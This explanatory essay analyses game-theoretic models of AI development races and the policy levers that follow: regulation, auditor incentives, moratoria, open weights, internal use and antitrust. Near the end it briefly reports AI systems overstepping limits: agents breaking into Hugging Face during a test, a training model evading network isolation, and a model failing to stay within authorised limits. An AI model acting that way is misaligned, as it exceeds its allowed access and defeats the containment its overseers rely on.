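In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A high *μ* means that capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions.

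A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance is worth *εse*/*μ*. But the team also makes its own victory more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain equals the cost when

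*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With more teams, each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. The benefit of cutting corners stays the same, so safety falls.

Now suppose everyone knows every team's capability. Only the gap *Δ* between the two most capable teams then matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. This would also be its probability of success, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The two values are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If *e* is 1 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and so takes an 80% risk of disaster.

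In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take fewer precautions. The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to teams with maximum enmity.

| Teams | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
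| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the last two rows show an exception. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, only a weak team cuts corners. A weak team is unlikely to win against four others, so five teams are safer than two.

Knowing rivals' capabilities adds to the danger because the two best teams may be closely matched even when both are very capable, and each then cuts corners because of the other. If teams know only their own capability, a disaster requires every team to be fairly weak, which is much rarer when skill matters. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

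Regulators need test results to know what a model can do, but a rival that sees the same results may speed up its own work. Confidential reports to regulators avoid some of that pressure. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need to agree to slow down.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such races. Its 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

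The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would be more careful than those facing 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker and not statistically significant in one version of the analysis. Another experiment would have to confirm both patterns. The players also risked only their own earnings, while a company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk.

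### When careless developers prosper

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team works out its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy strategies that have done well. In its model, a careless team works *v* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains.

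When the prize is large and close, two careful teams each win half the time. Two careless teams also win half the time each and finish *v* times as fast, but keep their gains only with probability 1 − *p*. The teams are therefore better off if all are careful when 1 is greater than *v*(1 − *p*), or

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

That doesn't mean careful behaviour will spread. A careless team takes the whole prize from a careful one and half the prize, on average, from another careless one. A careful team gets half against its own kind and nothing against a careless one. If the two types are equally common, careful teams do better only when 1/2 is greater than *v*(1 − *p*) × 3/2, or

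*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though all the teams would gain if everyone were careful, so regulation helps. Above 78%, teams are careful for their own sake, and below 33%, regulation would only delay something the teams are right to want. With more than two teams, the middle range grows because a larger group is more likely to contain a careless team that wins.

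When the prize is far off, income from current products matters more and careful teams do well. Han and colleagues find that strict monitoring can then discourage risks worth taking. They conclude that governments should know how close the prize is before regulating.

Their case against regulating low risks is weaker for model releases than for the race they describe. In their main model, a setback hurts only the careless team, and social welfare is the teams' average payoff. If a released model helped criminals attack hospitals, the developer might keep most of its gains. Outsiders' losses would make safety worthwhile for society at a lower *p*, but wouldn't stop careless developers from prospering.

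### Regulators and auditors who follow their own interests

Officials may shirk or accept favours, as earlier sections described. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) ask in *Trust AI Regulation?* whether honest enforcement would survive if regulators, like developers and users, copied whichever behaviour benefited them most.

In their basic model, a regulator receives funding when people use AI. Enforcement costs it *k*, and punishing a careless developer costs a further *m*. If *x* is the share of users who adopt AI and *y* is the share of developers who follow the rules, a regulator that enforces changes its payoff by

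−*k* − *x*(1 − *y*)*m*.

This is negative whatever the others do, so regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Heavier punishments make no difference, because nobody imposes them.

Paying regulators for each careless developer they catch works only for a while. Once developers comply, regulators have nobody to catch and stop looking, so careless developers return. In the model, it works better if users avoid AI overseen by regulators with a bad reputation. If funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, regulators gain from enforcing even when every developer complies, as long as more than an eighth of users do this. If enforcement costs 5, regulators lose by enforcing when every developer complies, however many users do this.

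Users can do this only if they can tell good regulators from bad ones, and the secrecy of the American review framework makes that difficult. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and finds that weak enforcement still lets unsafe strategies persist. Users also have little reason to protect strangers, so someone who gets good service from a chatbot may not care that it also helps hackers.

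In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) asks whether customers would switch to a more cautious product without pressure from a regulator. In the model, an AI that audits its own actions for harm competes with one that seeks its users' approval. The cautious AI displaces its rival only after enough people have adopted it, and even then its audit may fail to prevent harm if it applies values that differ from the community's.

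Private auditors have similar incentives. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, governments would set safety targets and AI companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator to show that they met the targets. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model regulators that choose between a thorough evaluation and a cheap one that detects nothing. Paying regulators a flat fee for every company they regulate doesn't improve quality, because those that choose the cheap evaluation keep more of the fee. Paying them only for the unsafe companies they catch doesn't work either, because companies behave well when they see that their regulator is thorough, which leaves the best regulators with no income.

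Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Suppose the payment is 2, thorough evaluation costs 1, and a thorough regulator misses nothing. The thorough regulator keeps 1, while a regulator that skips thorough evaluation keeps 2 unless the government discovers its failure. Thorough evaluation is more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of such failures. Private checks would therefore still require a government that could evaluate models itself.

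### A race that countries might choose to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common view that each country will always race for fear that others will. It considers two countries trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in almost all economically relevant fields. Each can race, or pause development to make the AI as safe as possible. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of disaster.

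A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster costs each country *C*, which can be far more than a country could lose by coming second. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team with maximum enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success.

Suppose the countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), and a country that races against a paused rival has an 82% chance of winning. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a country that pauses gives up most of its chance of winning but is still exposed to the disaster, so pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

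| Cost of disaster (*C*) | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

If one country is ahead, it may pause while the other races. This happens, for example, when *C* is 2.5 and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, but the other country has little chance unless it races.

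The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If racing brought a 5% risk of disaster, the lower threshold would be 2.9, even though racing would then give less of an advantage. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% figure from surveys of experts who disagree widely. In their model each country chooses only once, but real governments could resume development after a pause. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries.

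They also argue that governments are growing more worried about losing control of AI, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order as evidence. President Trump revoked that order, so concern can also fall. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe.

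### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing the race, and who would suffer. A country that expects a disaster to kill much of its own population has a reason to pause. A company cannot lose more than its own worth, so it may keep racing when its government would prefer to stop.

The incentive to race also depends on the value of second place. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that most race models are winner-takes-all, although open and proprietary AI models already coexist and serve different customers. If the loser in the moratorium example kept 30% of the value of winning, a country would pause alongside its rival once *C* exceeded 0.8, instead of 1.6.

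Information about rivals also plays a different role in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how capable rivals are can make a race more dangerous. In the middle range of the moratorium model, each country needs to know that the other has really paused, and without verification it would have to rely far more on trust. These findings are compatible, because inspectors could confirm that a training run had stopped without revealing how capable the AI system was.

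### Checkers that compete for business

Governments and cloud companies can also compete among themselves. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that companies may move to avoid burdensome rules, and that regulators may imitate more successful rivals. They left both for later models, but a small example shows what could happen.

Suppose two countries compete to host a developer whose jobs and taxes are worth 6 units. If their rules are equally strict, each has an even chance of attracting the developer, so its expected benefit is 3. If only one country relaxes its rules, it gets the developer. If either country has lax rules, the developer releases a dangerous model that does 2 units of harm to each country. A country that relaxes its rules alone therefore gets 4, so both are tempted to do it. If both relax their rules, each can expect 1 on average instead of 3.

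If the harm to each country were 4, relaxing alone would be worth only 2, and neither would want to go first. But once one had relaxed its rules, the other would gain by following, since the harm would happen anyway. A country might therefore keep its rules for years and then abandon them quickly.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments already reason this way. Its main American example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing the AI race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it did not become law. Companies may encourage such arguments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes one person's anonymous comment that racing contributes directly to lobbying for deregulation.

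Abiri thinks that a country gains little by giving up safety rules for speed, because others soon catch up. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The shrinking gap also weakens the case for vetoes, because if foreign developers catch up within months, a veto in one country delays a dangerous capability only by months. Abiri also argues that good rules can help companies innovate, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation.

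A company can't escape the European Union's AI Act just by moving its headquarters, because the Act applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based. The company would also have to give up its European customers. A government with a large market can therefore resist this kind of competition better than one that offers only a convenient location. Some companies might still leave. In 2023, Reuters reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI could leave the EU if its rules were too onerous.

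Cloud companies may compete for developers by giving up their power to refuse service. A developer that is free to change providers can demand a contract that limits when its service may be suspended. The provider loses nothing at first by agreeing, because no dangerous model exists yet, but it may be unable to suspend service once one does. A law that set the same minimum conditions for every provider would remove this incentive, at least within one country.

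### How long a veto delays open models

Developers can avoid later vetoes by publishing a model's weights, which others can then retrain to remove the safeguards. A cloud company can refuse to host a copy, but it cannot stop someone with suitable hardware from running one. Any veto over an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication, but the American review framework reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models.

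Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A more recent comparison shows a gap in benchmark points rather than months. In September 2026, Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Xiaomi figures published in SiliconANGLE. Artificial Analysis scored the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. These measures cover general ability, and the gap in hacking or biology could be larger or smaller.

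Suppose one closed developer finishes a dangerous model in January, a closed rival matches it in March, and an open-weight developer matches it in April. A veto over the first developer delays deployment by two months, and a veto over both closed developers delays it by three. After that, anyone can download a model with the same capability. The delay could be longer if the open-weight developer had planned to train on the closed models' answers, because it couldn't collect answers from a model that nobody released.

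A few months can be useful if defenders spend them fixing flaws in their software, as Anthropic's partners set out to do with Mythos Preview. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, 51% are left after three months and 26% after six. Many organisations install patches slowly, so attackers might still find old flaws in hospitals and small businesses.

Biological defences generally take longer to prepare than cyber defences. In three months, companies that make DNA to order could tighten their checks on what customers buy, but nobody is likely to develop and distribute a vaccine against an unknown disease. The warning a veto provides may therefore be adequate for cyberattacks but far too short for a biological weapon.

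Blocking open weights also harms people who would use them well. Researchers can examine an open model in detail, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a cloud company. Open models protect users from a provider that cuts them off for commercial or political reasons. These benefits are strongest for models without dangerous abilities, so a rule requiring tests for those abilities before publication would do less damage than a ban on open weights.

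### Models that never leave the company

A dangerous model may cause harm before anyone applies to release it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a model in training got around its network isolation. A veto over public release would have come too late to stop either incident.

Developers also use their models for real work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, although the figure doesn't show how much of that code came from unreleased models. In October, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. The papers show how much benefit, as well as risk, an unreleased model can bring a company.

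Blocking a model's release may even encourage its developer to use it internally. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build its next model, or nine with help from the one it has just finished. If a regulator blocks the finished model's release but lets the developer use it, the developer loses sales but can still build the next model three months sooner. It may also have more computing power for research, because it isn't serving the blocked model to customers. Rivals and regulators would find it harder to see how capable the developer's systems had become.

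Few laws cover developers' internal use of their models. California's law requires only reports about it, and China's covers only services offered to the public. Testing under the proposed American AI Security Act would take place before a model's first release, but employees might already have been using the model for months. The EU's AI Act generally exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

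The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted use inside Anthropic, but only by barring foreign employees. A general rule would have to apply earlier, perhaps when a developer first gives a model access to the internet, lets it change important code or allows it to work for long periods without supervision. The regulator would need to act quickly, because developers produce many test versions and slow reviews would stop ordinary research.

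A compute provider could physically stop internal use, because an unreleased model needs chips too. But the provider usually cannot tell whether a customer's machines are serving the public, running a test or helping employees write code. For now, the main restraints on internal use are the developer's own rules and staff.

### Restraint when rivals keep going

Voluntary rules can cover internal use and training, but competition makes them hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

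The argument for this change is reasonable. If one careful company stops while equally capable rivals continue, a less careful company may win. But if every company pauses only when it is well ahead, nobody pauses in a close race. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams that know one another's capabilities take the greatest risks when the race is close.

OpenAI showed in September that a company can still hold back a model under competition. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra, so it gave up an improvement but not its main source of income. The decision would be stronger evidence of lasting restraint if a rival had already released a much better model.

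In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate a slowdown and admit outside evaluators. He also called for international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". So far, the companies have made more progress on admitting evaluators, which each can do without the others' agreement, than on setting a shared pace.

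An agreement to slow down could also break competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to delay their products may look like a cartel. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Companies can share safety research or agree on tests with less legal risk, because each remains free to decide when to release its models.

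Governments could reduce the antitrust problem by setting the pace of AI development themselves, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another. Congress could also exempt a supervised agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already offers an antitrust defence for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements, though it's unclear whether that would cover a slowdown in AI. Supervision would matter because the largest developers could otherwise choose a pace that suited them and kept out newcomers.

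In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert suggests that developers could instead set up a mutual insurer, a company owned by the businesses it insures. The insurer could set minimum standards and pay for safety research, and members would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of accidents. It would have to avoid becoming a cartel. The least careful developer would also have the most to gain by staying out, unless the law required every developer to be insured.
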